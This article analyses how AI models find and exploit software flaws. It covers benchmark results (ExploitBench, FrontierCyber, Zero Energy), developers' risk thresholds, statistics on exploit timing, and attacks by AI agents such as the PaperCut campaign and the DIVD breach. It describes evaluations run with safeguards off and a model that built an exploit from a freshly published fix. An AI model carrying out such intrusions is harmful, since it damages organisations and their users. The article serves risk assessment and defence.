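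Project Glasswing also gives about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software. In its first month, they reported more than 10,000 high or critical flaws. Anthropic doesn't say how many have been confirmed, and outsiders can't examine most of the code. The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 while testing the model are firmer evidence, because Firefox's developers thought they were worth fixing. GPT-6 Cyber later found more flaws, so 271 was not the full total.

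### How good is the reply to Schneier?

According to Anthropic, 9.4% of the checked reports were wrong in May and 5.8% in November. These figures are the best available response to Schneier and Lie. They make it unlikely that most of the flaws the model reports are imaginary, but they are weaker evidence that many of those flaws matter.

Anthropic counts a finding as real if the bug exists, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so most of curl's 36 "just a bug" reports could qualify. The firms also work for Anthropic, which describes the rate as only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable. That number is much smaller, at 629, though it also depends on how much time maintainers have.

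Maintainers often rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. In August, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The comparison covers only flaws whose details were public by then, so the gap may be different for the rest.

Garrity also doubts the rate of real findings, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, since the withdrawals include an unknown number of correct reports. Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, if the flaw was already known, or if an edit gave the finding a new entry.

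An average rate can also be misleading for a particular program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and a model wrongly flags one in a thousand, or about 10 in total. If the model also finds 100 real flaws, 9% of its reports are wrong. If the program is so well tested that the model finds only two, 83% are wrong, even though the model wrongly flags functions at the same rate. This may partly explain why curl rejected four of Mythos Preview's five reports while the average across other projects was much better.

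After the May report, Schneier still objected, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it withheld. The public ledger now includes some of these details, but only for flaws whose disclosure period has ended. Even complete details, which would show how many reports were right, would not show how many flaws the model missed.

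### Estimating how many are left

Software testers can estimate how many flaws a program contains by searching it twice and counting the flaws that turn up in both searches. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

In an invented example, two independent searches find 40 and 50 flaws, with 10 in common. The second search found 10 of the first search's 40, which is a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the program, then its 50 finds are a quarter of the total:

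$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 50}{10} = 200$$

Together the searches found 80 different flaws, so about 120 remain.

The calculation assumes that a flaw found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Two searches with similar models will usually violate this, because both find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Suppose that 200 flaws really exist and 50 of them are easy. The first search finds 35 easy flaws and five hard ones, and the second finds 45 easy and five hard. The totals are 40 and 50 again, but now we would expect about 32 flaws in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimate falls to

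$$N \approx \frac{40 \times 50}{32} \approx 63$$

and only about five flaws seem to remain, when the true number is 142. In effect, the formula has estimated how many flaws are easy for this kind of model.

The estimate can be tried on real models using results from SEC-bench Pro, because the number of flaws in that test is known. Lee and colleagues report how many flaws GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each triggered in the two browser engines, and how many at least one of them triggered. The estimates below are calculated from those figures.

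| | V8 | SpiderMonkey |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by GPT-5.5 | 49 | 46 |
| Triggered by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 29 |
| Triggered by both | 21 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 54 | 67 |
| Actual total | 103 | 104 |
| Estimated number left | 3 | 12 |
| Actual number left | 52 | 49 |

For V8, the estimate suggests that the two models had found almost all the flaws, but they had missed half. Their searches weren't independent even though the models come from different companies and used different agent software, so switching supplier isn't enough to make two searches independent. These were also directed searches with hints, and open searches might overlap more or less.

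The estimate can also be too high. If one team searches the code that reads pictures and another searches the code that prints them, they will find few of the same flaws however thorough they are, and this small overlap will greatly inflate the estimated total. When two similar models search the same code, the result is better treated as a rough minimum.

### Unknown flaws that turn up in other tests

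Some tests on known flaws reveal new ones by accident. SEC-bench Pro runs each input on the flawed, repaired and latest versions of the software. If an input still crashes the latest version, it may have triggered a flaw that nobody has fixed.

Lee and colleagues found two unreported flaws in V8 this way, and one in SpiderMonkey that turned out to be a duplicate. One of the V8 flaws allowed an escape from the engine's sandbox. The researchers developed that flaw into an exploit that ran their own code, and Google paid them a $20,000 bounty. The bounty is unusually good confirmation that the flaw was serious, since Google had no reason to reward a trivial bug.

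But these finds don't give a rate of discovery. In all 2,064 runs of the main evaluation (six models on 344 flaws each), the agent was looking for a particular known flaw and had no reason to keep searching once it had triggered it. The agents also concentrated on files where somebody had already found a serious flaw, and such files may well contain more flaws than average.

The CyberGym tests by Wang and colleagues also found new flaws. NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* reports 17, of which 15 were zero-days. It gives the AI systems' share as about 2% "of total flaws" but doesn't specify the total. The total can't be every flaw in the software CyberGym covers, because nobody knows how many there are.

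### Real systems with a fixed goal

Irregular's FrontierCyber gives every model the same real target and the same goal, but leaves each model to find its own way in. A target may be a phone, a router, a database or a web service, with its normal defences switched on wherever possible. In one task, the model controls a phone app with no special permissions and must obtain a file from the Downloads folder. In another, it must build a web page that takes control when a browser opens it. Irregular places a secret value where the model can get it only by reaching the goal.

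Irregular has to estimate how difficult each task is, because it doesn't plant a flaw or know a solution when it sets the task. It considers, for example, how much scrutiny the software has had, how many flaws people have found in it and how many defences an attacker would have to get past. It sorts the tasks into four difficulty bands and revises its estimates after seeing how models perform.

Because full solutions are rare, Irregular also looks for signs of partial success. For example, it might install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the model control of only the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

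Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 tasks, or just under 10%. Irregular evaluated the model with OpenAI, without the public version's safeguards. In one case the model started with a read-only account on a widely used database and managed to run commands on the server, which Irregular estimates would take an experienced person several days. The model also solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single-objective tasks at least once, so those easier tasks could no longer show its limits.

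The 197 are tasks, not flaws, and one flaw might solve several tasks on the same device. Some of the 178 unsolved tasks may be impossible, in which case the 10% success rate understates how well the model did on the possible ones. Comparing a model tested in June with one tested in September would be unfair, even on identical tasks, because some of the flaws may have become public in between. Irregular therefore compares only models that it tests at the same time. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, which suggests that searches by two generations of one company's models are not independent.

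FrontierCyber's tasks are private, which keeps the answers out of training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Outsiders also can't easily tell how many of the 19 successes were discoveries. Some tasks use old software with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately because they measure exploitation rather than discovery. At least one of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes fell between the two. In a task that required escaping from a sandbox, the model noticed that developers had added a bug fix to the public source code 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the fix concerned security and had a working exploit within five hours of the fix's appearance. Users could not install the repaired version until four days later, so the flaw was still a zero-day, but the model had learned where to look from the fix.

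## What success on known flaws implies about unknown ones

The results of a search for unknown flaws are slow to check and hard for outsiders to reproduce, while anyone with the money can run a public test such as ExploitBench. Many of the scores a company uses to judge how dangerous a new model is therefore come from flaws that others have already found and fixed. The company needs to know how well those scores predict the model's success on flaws that nobody has found.

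### The companies' thresholds

This question is hardest to avoid for OpenAI, because its top cyber threshold explicitly mentions zero-days. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which models need stronger protection. A model reaches Critical, the top level, if it can either find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

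The level below, High, covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". An old flaw that many machines still have could count as operationally relevant, so this level doesn't depend on zero-days in the same way.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold, for a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Additional harm means harm beyond what attackers would do without generative AI. The threshold doesn't mention zero-days, so a model that could exploit only known flaws would meet it if enough important machines lacked the patches.

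Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models, has no cyber threshold. The security blog rud.is (2026) points out that Anthropic's August risk report has no chapter or formal rating for cyber offence, although the subject prompted more of the report's changes than any other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, also reports its cyber tests separately from the policy's risk findings. At least two of the four tests in the card's summary, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, use known flaws. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts abilities into tiers to meet a California law.

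### From known flaws to unknown ones

The case for treating known-flaw scores as evidence about zero-days has four steps:

1. Exploiting a known flaw takes skills that a zero-day attack also needs.
2. A model that has those skills lacks only the ability to discover flaws.
3. Discovery improves with the same general skill at reading and testing code.
4. So a high score on known flaws is evidence that a model can attack with zero-days.

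The overlap in skills is real, since an attacker who has just discovered a memory error must still turn it into control.

GPT-5.5 is an example of a model that lacks these skills. Before releasing it in April 2026, OpenAI ran a test called VulnLMP, in which it gave the model widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and let it pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. OpenAI treated a crash as only a lead until the model produced repeatable proof that an attacker could gain something.

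GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High, found credible memory errors in hardened programs. In some cases it could read memory, change it or divert the program's execution. But it never completed an exploit chain, the series of exploits needed to go from, say, a web page to control of the machine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes this mainly to poor "exploit development judgment" and not to the breadth of the search.

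The scores on known flaws were consistent with this. That spring, GPT-5.5 had the description and patch for each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, but hijacked execution through only one. It would have been surprising if the model had done much better when it also had to find the flaw.

Some zero-day attacks don't need this kind of skill. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model found a flaw in a widely used cloud database that let anyone read and change any data without logging in. Exploiting a flaw like that probably takes little work once it is found, so a test of browser exploits would be a poor guide to whether a model could do it.

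### Choosing which leads to pursue

To exploit unknown flaws, a model that writes good exploits must also be able to find leads and choose which ones to pursue. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 struggled to decide which leads deserved more work, to turn crashes into controlled primitives, and to rule out bugs that could only crash the program. A known-flaw test mostly measures the ability to turn a crash into control, because the tester has already chosen the lead by including the flaw.

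A model searching for unknown flaws may find hundreds of crashes but have time to investigate only a few properly. ExploitGym supplies one input that triggers one flaw in every task, so a model could do well there and still waste its time in a real search on crashes that can't be exploited.

Other results for GPT-5.5 show that a high score can mislead if the targets are easy. The model reached the top of OpenAI's set of professional hacking puzzles. It also completed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI built around weaknesses likely to occur in practice. OpenAI still concluded that GPT-5.5 couldn't devise novel attacks on hardened targets, because the model did poorly whenever it had to find and exploit new flaws.

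### Whether discovery keeps pace

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical, have both taken several tests on known and unknown flaws. The results come from OpenAI, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | Flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Known | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Known | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| OpenAI's recent V8 flaws | Known, but newer than Astra's training data | 5.5% | 39.0% |
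| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Mostly unknown | 34 of 226 tasks | 86 of 226 tasks |
| OpenAI's Sandbox Bench | All but one unpublished | 1 of 22 tasks | 10 of 22 tasks |
| AISI's Zero Energy | No planted way in | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Astra did better on all six tests, so the known-flaw scores ranked these two models correctly, but they gave little indication of how large Astra's lead would be. Astra's score was 1.3 times Sol's on ExploitBench and ten times Sol's on Sandbox Bench.

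Sandbox Bench is unusual because it uses flaws that OpenAI knows about but the public doesn't. The targets are programs that run other code, read complicated files or filter outgoing network traffic. The model gets the source code and must recover a secret from each target. Every target has a flaw, so the test yields a success rate. Models can't have read the answers in advance, because nearly all the flaws are unpublished. This advantage is temporary because OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the maintainers, and the test will become an ordinary known-flaw test once the details are public.

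The table fits the idea that discovery and exploitation improve together, but it's weak evidence that improvement in one causes improvement in the other. Both models come from OpenAI, which could have produced the same pattern by training Astra more intensively on finding flaws and, separately, on exploiting them.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities. Fuzzers have found flaws for decades without being able to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test but didn't gain full control through any of them.

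A more direct way to use known flaws as evidence about discovery is to ask a model to rediscover them. Anthropic did this with 1,829 published flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) adds that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, which puts the older model at about

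$$\frac{89.6\%}{1.144} \approx 78\%$$

Mozilla saw a much bigger change in live use. Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said that Mythos 5.2's discovery results were roughly double those of Mythos 5.1 when each scanned Firefox.

The two figures may be compatible. Mozilla had spent the year fixing what earlier Claude models found, so the flaws left in Firefox were disproportionately ones those models tended to miss. In Anthropic's test, the share of flaws that the model missed fell from about 22% to about 10%. A small rise in a high score can therefore mean many more finds in software that older models have searched.

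I wouldn't put much weight on the match, though.

Grinstead didn't define the results that doubled, and Firefox's code had changed between the two scans. Mediasat also mentions a footnote in which Anthropic rates Mythos 5.2 about the same as Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations, so the lead on rediscovery may not extend to other tasks.

### How OpenAI reached its rating of Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

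The perfect ExploitBench score is weak support for that conclusion. Astra got 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, and contamination may have inflated the score. The 39.0% result on recent V8 flaws is better evidence of Astra's ability to write exploits.

OpenAI reports that during the test on recent flaws, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an exploit chain. V8 is among the programs most heavily searched for flaws in the world, so this is impressive evidence that a model working on a known flaw can also find new ones when an exploit requires them. The result doesn't give a rate of discovery, and it makes the 39.0% harder to interpret, since part of the score may reflect zero-day discovery as well as skill with the assigned flaws.

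Two direct tests, one on a browser and one on an operating system kernel, provided the evidence closest to the threshold's wording. Astra had the source code, working builds, ordinary research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of the task. OpenAI's experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

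Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's sandbox and run its own code. The experts then noticed that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's defences, and asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's two descriptions of that attack differ on whether it used one unknown flaw or several.

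These tests required discovery, exploitation, and the judgment about leads that GPT-5.5 had lacked. But they cover only two products, and the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI has withheld the products' names while the maintainers work on fixes, so outsiders can't yet check how well defended the targets were. Web access also makes it harder to confirm that the flaws were new, because a model can learn of a flaw from a fix that is public but not yet released, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Irregular's test.

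Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra's successful attacks used unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none was against a fully hardened target. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven tasks in the hardest band, Elite. Seven tasks are too few to rule out a substantial success rate. If the tasks were independent, a model with a true success rate of 41% would still fail all seven about once in 40 tries.

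Irregular's easier bands don't track difficulty very well either. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives Sol's success rate as 14% on Easy tasks, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. A failure in the Elite band is therefore less informative than the label suggests.

The difference between OpenAI's success and Irregular's failures on hardened targets could come from differences in the products, the time allowed, the number of subagents, or the access to source code and the web. "Critical" seems a reasonable rating on this evidence, though generalizing from two products to "many" systems took some judgment. Waiting for a longer list of products would have meant developing the model under weaker safeguards.

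### A network with no planted way in

Both Astra models took over Zero Energy, an AISI range that simulates a hardened company network for practising attacks. This range comes closer to the other route to Critical, which is a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. In AISI's earlier ranges, attackers could get in through common weaknesses such as unpatched software, bad settings and reused passwords. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed one of these earlier ranges, a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take an expert 20 hours.

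Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI didn't plant a way in and didn't know of one.

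According to Help Net Security, the models started on one machine with network access but no login details. AISI told them only their objective, which was to obtain an administrator's credential from the research section. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, designing their own experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

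A range like this tests discovery and exploitation together, because a model must both find weaknesses and use them to reach the credential. Success therefore shows that the model has enough of both abilities for this network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but that result alone doesn't show whether it missed the weaknesses or couldn't use them.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem cut short its twelfth. These results show that the models are very reliable on this network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks because all 23 successes were on the same one.

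Several of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- Nobody, human or AI, responded to alarms.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer defences.

Because of the router mistake, the models started from what AISI calls "assumed compromise", as if an earlier attack had already got them inside the network. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once inside, but not of whether they could have broken in. AISI plans to fix the mistake and to test future models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

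Zero Energy also isn't a pure test of zero-days. Its software had no patches from September 2026 or later, so a route that was new to AISI might have used a flaw that the software's maker had since fixed. Other routes might have relied on bad settings rather than software flaws. The models still had to search for routes themselves, because they worked offline and had no hints.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI still thinks the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

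### Low scores and perfect scores

A model that can't exploit the flaws it is told about probably can't exploit those it has to find. This was a fair inference about GPT-5.5 and hardened browsers in the spring of 2026, and VulnLMP supported it. But a low success rate per flaw doesn't guarantee a low success rate per target.

Suppose a browser has 50 undiscovered flaws, and a model finds each with a probability of 50% and exploits those it finds at GPT-5.5's rate of one in 41. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one working exploit is

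$$1 - \left(1 - 0.5 \times \frac{1}{41}\right)^{50} \approx 46\%$$

The real chance was probably much lower, because attempts by the same model aren't independent. A model that doesn't know how to get past a defence will fail on every flaw behind it. Still, the calculation shows why testers can't treat a 2% score on known flaws as a 2% chance of a successful attack.

A low score on hardened software is weak evidence that less hardened software is safe. GPT-5.5 did badly on V8 but discovered an unknown flaw in ComfyUI. A model can also score low because the time limit was short or because it refused the task.

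Even when the reassurance is justified, it may not last. OpenAI published its High rating of GPT-5.5 on 23 April and announced 15 weeks later that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. AISI was surprised too. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

Perfect scores no longer separate strong models, and near the top a simple count can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 of Irregular's short tasks at least once, while Astra solved 20. Irregular nevertheless found Astra stronger on these tasks, as it did on live targets. Astra's average success rate was 100% in two of the three skills that the tasks cover, so both of its failures must have been in the third, evading detection. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, but the counts alone gave no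 reason to expect that OpenAI would rate Astra Critical and not Sol.

Known-flaw tests remain useful as a warning if testers keep replacing the flaws. They are cheap enough to run on every new model, and a jump like the one from 5.5% to 39.0% on recent V8 flaws is a good reason to start a direct test, in which the model searches real, defended software. The direct test is still necessary because only it shows whether a model can choose its own leads and turn one into an attack.

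## What each kind of flaw contributes to real attacks

A model's skill with one kind of flaw adds to real harm only if attackers benefit from that kind of flaw. Several organisations publish figures on the flaws attackers use, and at first the figures seem to contradict one another.

Flashpoint, which sells threat information, reports in its post *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* that n-days make up over 80% of the exploited flaws it has tracked over four years. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which introduces the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the first attack came on average about seven days before the patch. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, which documents a much-quoted website by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, reports that attackers had exploited 54% of the flaws in its 2025 data by the day of disclosure. VulnCheck, which has its own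 catalogue of exploited flaws, puts the figure for the same year at 29% in *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

All of these can be correct because the sources choose different flaws and start counting from different dates. Each source counts a flaw once, at its first known use in an attack.

| Source | Flaws counted | Time runs from | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | Exploited flaws in its own catalogue | Disclosure | Mean of 44 days |
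| Google Cloud | Exploited flaws that Google tracks | Release of the patch | Mean of about −7 days |
| Zero Day Clock | Exploited flaws with a 2025 CVE number | Publication in the US National Vulnerability Database | Median of 0 days; 54% by that day |
| VulnCheck | Flaws first seen in an attack in 2025 | Publication of the CVE record | Median of 120 days; 29% by that day |

### How the figures fit together

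A mean can be negative even if most of the flaws are n-days. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, nine of them five days after the patch and one 115 days before it. Then 90% of the flaws are n-days at first use, but the mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 5 - 115}{10} = -7 \text{ days}$$

So Google's figure is compatible with Flashpoint's 80%. It doesn't show that attackers "routinely" attack before the patch, as Google Cloud puts it, because a few long-running secret campaigns could produce the same mean. The trend is still worth taking seriously, since Google's mean went from 63 days after the patch in 2018 to one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

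The measured time to exploitation also depends on the starting date. Google counts from the patch, and VulnCheck counts from the CVE record. If a company releases a patch on the 1st of the month, attackers strike on the 10th and the CVE record appears on the 20th, Google would record nine days and VulnCheck minus ten. Gaps like this do occur, as Copy Fail's fix and its CVE number were three weeks apart.

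The Zero Day Clock and VulnCheck disagree much less than you would think from their percentages. The Clock found that about 261 of 483 flaws (54%) were attacked by the day of publication, and VulnCheck found 256 of 884 (29%). The two counts are almost the same, as expected, since the Clock takes many of its dates from VulnCheck. The percentages differ because the totals do. VulnCheck counts a flaw in the year attackers first used it, and its 2025 total includes 320 flaws that were already more than a year old. The Clock goes by the year in the flaw's CVE number, so it counts most of those old flaws in earlier years.

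### Why the newest flaws look so fast

The Clock's grouping makes exploitation look faster in recent years even if attackers' speed stays the same. For example, attackers might eventually exploit 100 of the flaws disclosed on a certain day, 30 of them that same day and the other 70 at a steady rate over the next five years. After five years, the Clock would show that 30% were exploited by the day of disclosure, with a median delay of about 520 days. But after six months, attackers would have exploited only 37 of the flaws, so the Clock would show 81% and a median of zero.

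This problem strongly affects the real 2026 figures. In May, Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reported that the Clock's zero-day share had reached 73.2% and that its mean time to exploit had fallen to just over a day. The Clock's own documentation, audited on 11 May, lists 68% and 2.4 days for 2026, based on only 44 flaws. A flaw published that year could be at most about 130 days old, so flaws that took longer than that to exploit could not yet appear in the data. The small sample also gives the 68% figure a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. StackHawk (2026), a security company that otherwise defends the Clock, also cautions that 2026 is a partial year.

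The oldest figures can instead overstate the delay before the first attack. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that almost nobody kept a catalogue of exploited flaws in 2018, the first year in the data. The Clock normally uses the date a flaw entered a catalogue as the date of the first attack. If attackers exploited a flaw within a week in July 2018, but it entered CISA's catalogue only when that opened in November 2021, the Clock would record a delay of over three years. For older flaws, the Clock's operators partly correct for this by using dates from a database of exploits, but the date of an exploit isn't the date of an attack either.

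Jericho also complains that the project doesn't define "exploit". An earlier version of the project's method, described on Zero Day Clock's "About" page, started from the first sign of an exploit, which could be a proof of concept on the code-sharing site GitHub. The current version includes only flaws with confirmed attacks, but it still counts a flaw as a zero-day if the first attack came on the day of disclosure. An attacker who reads an advisory in the morning and uses it that afternoon therefore raises the zero-day share.

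Different methods can give very different figures for the time from disclosure to exploit. An older Flashpoint table puts the 2020 average at 6.47 days, while the company's recent post puts it at 745 days. The older table seems to measure the time until someone published an exploit, and the newer post measures the time until someone observed an attack.

Attackers have probably become somewhat faster, but the better evidence is mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first attack in VulnCheck's data fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23% over the same period. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025. Part of the fall in the median could reflect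 the rising number of new flaws, because a catalogue with more new flaws will have a lower median age at first attack.

### What the catalogues leave out

Most published flaws never appear in a known attack. Garrity counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVE records published in those six months. This percentage only approximates the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because the 495 include older ones. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 were more than a year old when attackers first used them. The percentage also leaves out flaws published in 2026 that attackers won't exploit until 2027 or later.

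The ratio of exploited flaws to published ones was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). It fell because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number of exploited ones. Compared with the previous six months, CVE records rose by 45% and newly exploited flaws by 10%.

Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), and he concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be exploited. That is a fair conclusion about flaws reported to maintainers, but we can infer little from it about flaws that attackers find with AI, since attackers don't report theirs.

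The catalogues also differ on which flaws attackers have exploited. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495 exploited flaws, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239, and CISA's catalogue lists 82.

All these figures count flaws rather than attacks, which is their most serious limitation for estimating harm. A flaw that a spy used once adds as much to the total as one that criminals used on thousands of machines. In Mandiant's cases from 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before there was a patch, and three more groups exploited it afterwards. A catalogue that records first use would list the flaw as one zero-day.

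### The PaperCut campaign

In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws first as zero-days and then as n-days. Both were in PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printers. One flaw let an attacker reach the administrator's settings without logging in, and the other let the attacker run commands on the server.

On 27 August, PaperCut's maker warned customers that attackers were already using a flaw in the program. A university's security team had told the company how the attack worked. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that the first emergency patches came out early on 28 August, Australian time, and that attackers could get around them. By 1 September the company had released a third version of the patches and told everyone who had installed either of the first two to update again.

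The security company GreyNoise reconstructed what another attacker did next. This attacker, probably a Russian speaker, directed AI agents built from OpenAI's Codex software and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the program's versions from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | The agents compare the versions and develop exploits |
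| 16:35 | They build a private test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
| 18:39 | They run commands on a real victim's server, in Australia |
| 21:00 | They gain full control of that victim's Windows network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign begins and breaks into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 2 September, 15:45 | The agents break into the last of at least 440 servers |

The attacker went from an empty folder to the first victim in just under four hours. That time isn't a reliable measure of how fast the model can write an exploit, because the attacker also searched for published exploits, and Rapid7 noted on 31 August that one was available in Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools. Chris Rohlf's objection to the GPT-4 study applies here too.

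The 440 servers belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and nearly half were in education. The agents collected passwords or other login data from 280 of the servers. They gained full control of the Windows network at only 12 organisations, about 3%. This percentage understates what the attacker could have done, because the attacker didn't promptly follow up every break-in. Gaining full control took the agents between five minutes and about two and a half hours.

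The published statistics count the PaperCut flaws as zero-days because attackers used them before the advisory. Attackers hit the 440 servers after it, when any owner could read the warning and install at least an incomplete patch. Nobody has published a count of the earlier victims, so the n-day phase may not have done more harm than the zero-day phase. But it clearly did a great deal of harm, which statistics that classify flaws by their first use don't capture.

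Criminals could do this before they had AI agents. Several groups, including ransomware gangs, widely exploited another PaperCut flaw in 2023. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on files that the 2026 attacker left on an open web server, concludes that AI mainly reduced human effort. The techniques were familiar, but the agents did the repetitive work of sorting hundreds of servers, recording why each attempt had failed, changing the program and trying again, up to 100 times.

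### Attacks with zero-days that AI found

Until late 2026, no attackers were confirmed to have broken into a real system with a zero-day that AI had found. The closest case came in May, when Google reported a criminal group's plan to exploit an unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Observed Using AI to Develop Zero-Day for the First Time* explains that the flaw let attackers bypass two-factor login. The tool's maker fixed the flaw before the group could use it, as The Spokesman-Review's *Hackers used AI to build zero-day attack, Google researchers say* also reports.

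Google was highly confident that AI had helped both find and exploit the flaw. Some of its evidence came from the exploit code, which had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Those are good signs that a language model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

In September, an AI agent used two zero-days in the helpdesk program Zammad to break into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group of mostly volunteer researchers who warn people about flaws in their systems. DIVD described the attack as loud and messy, and said the agent took full control of the server within seconds of getting in but also sabotaged one of its own attacks (Help Net Security, *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit*, 2026). Nobody has established whether the agent found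 the two flaws itself or got them from a person.

Amazon reported the first well-documented case in November. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), Amazon's investigators found an attacker's control panel on the internet without a password. It contained the AI agents' instructions and a history of their actions. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for automated security testing. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China.

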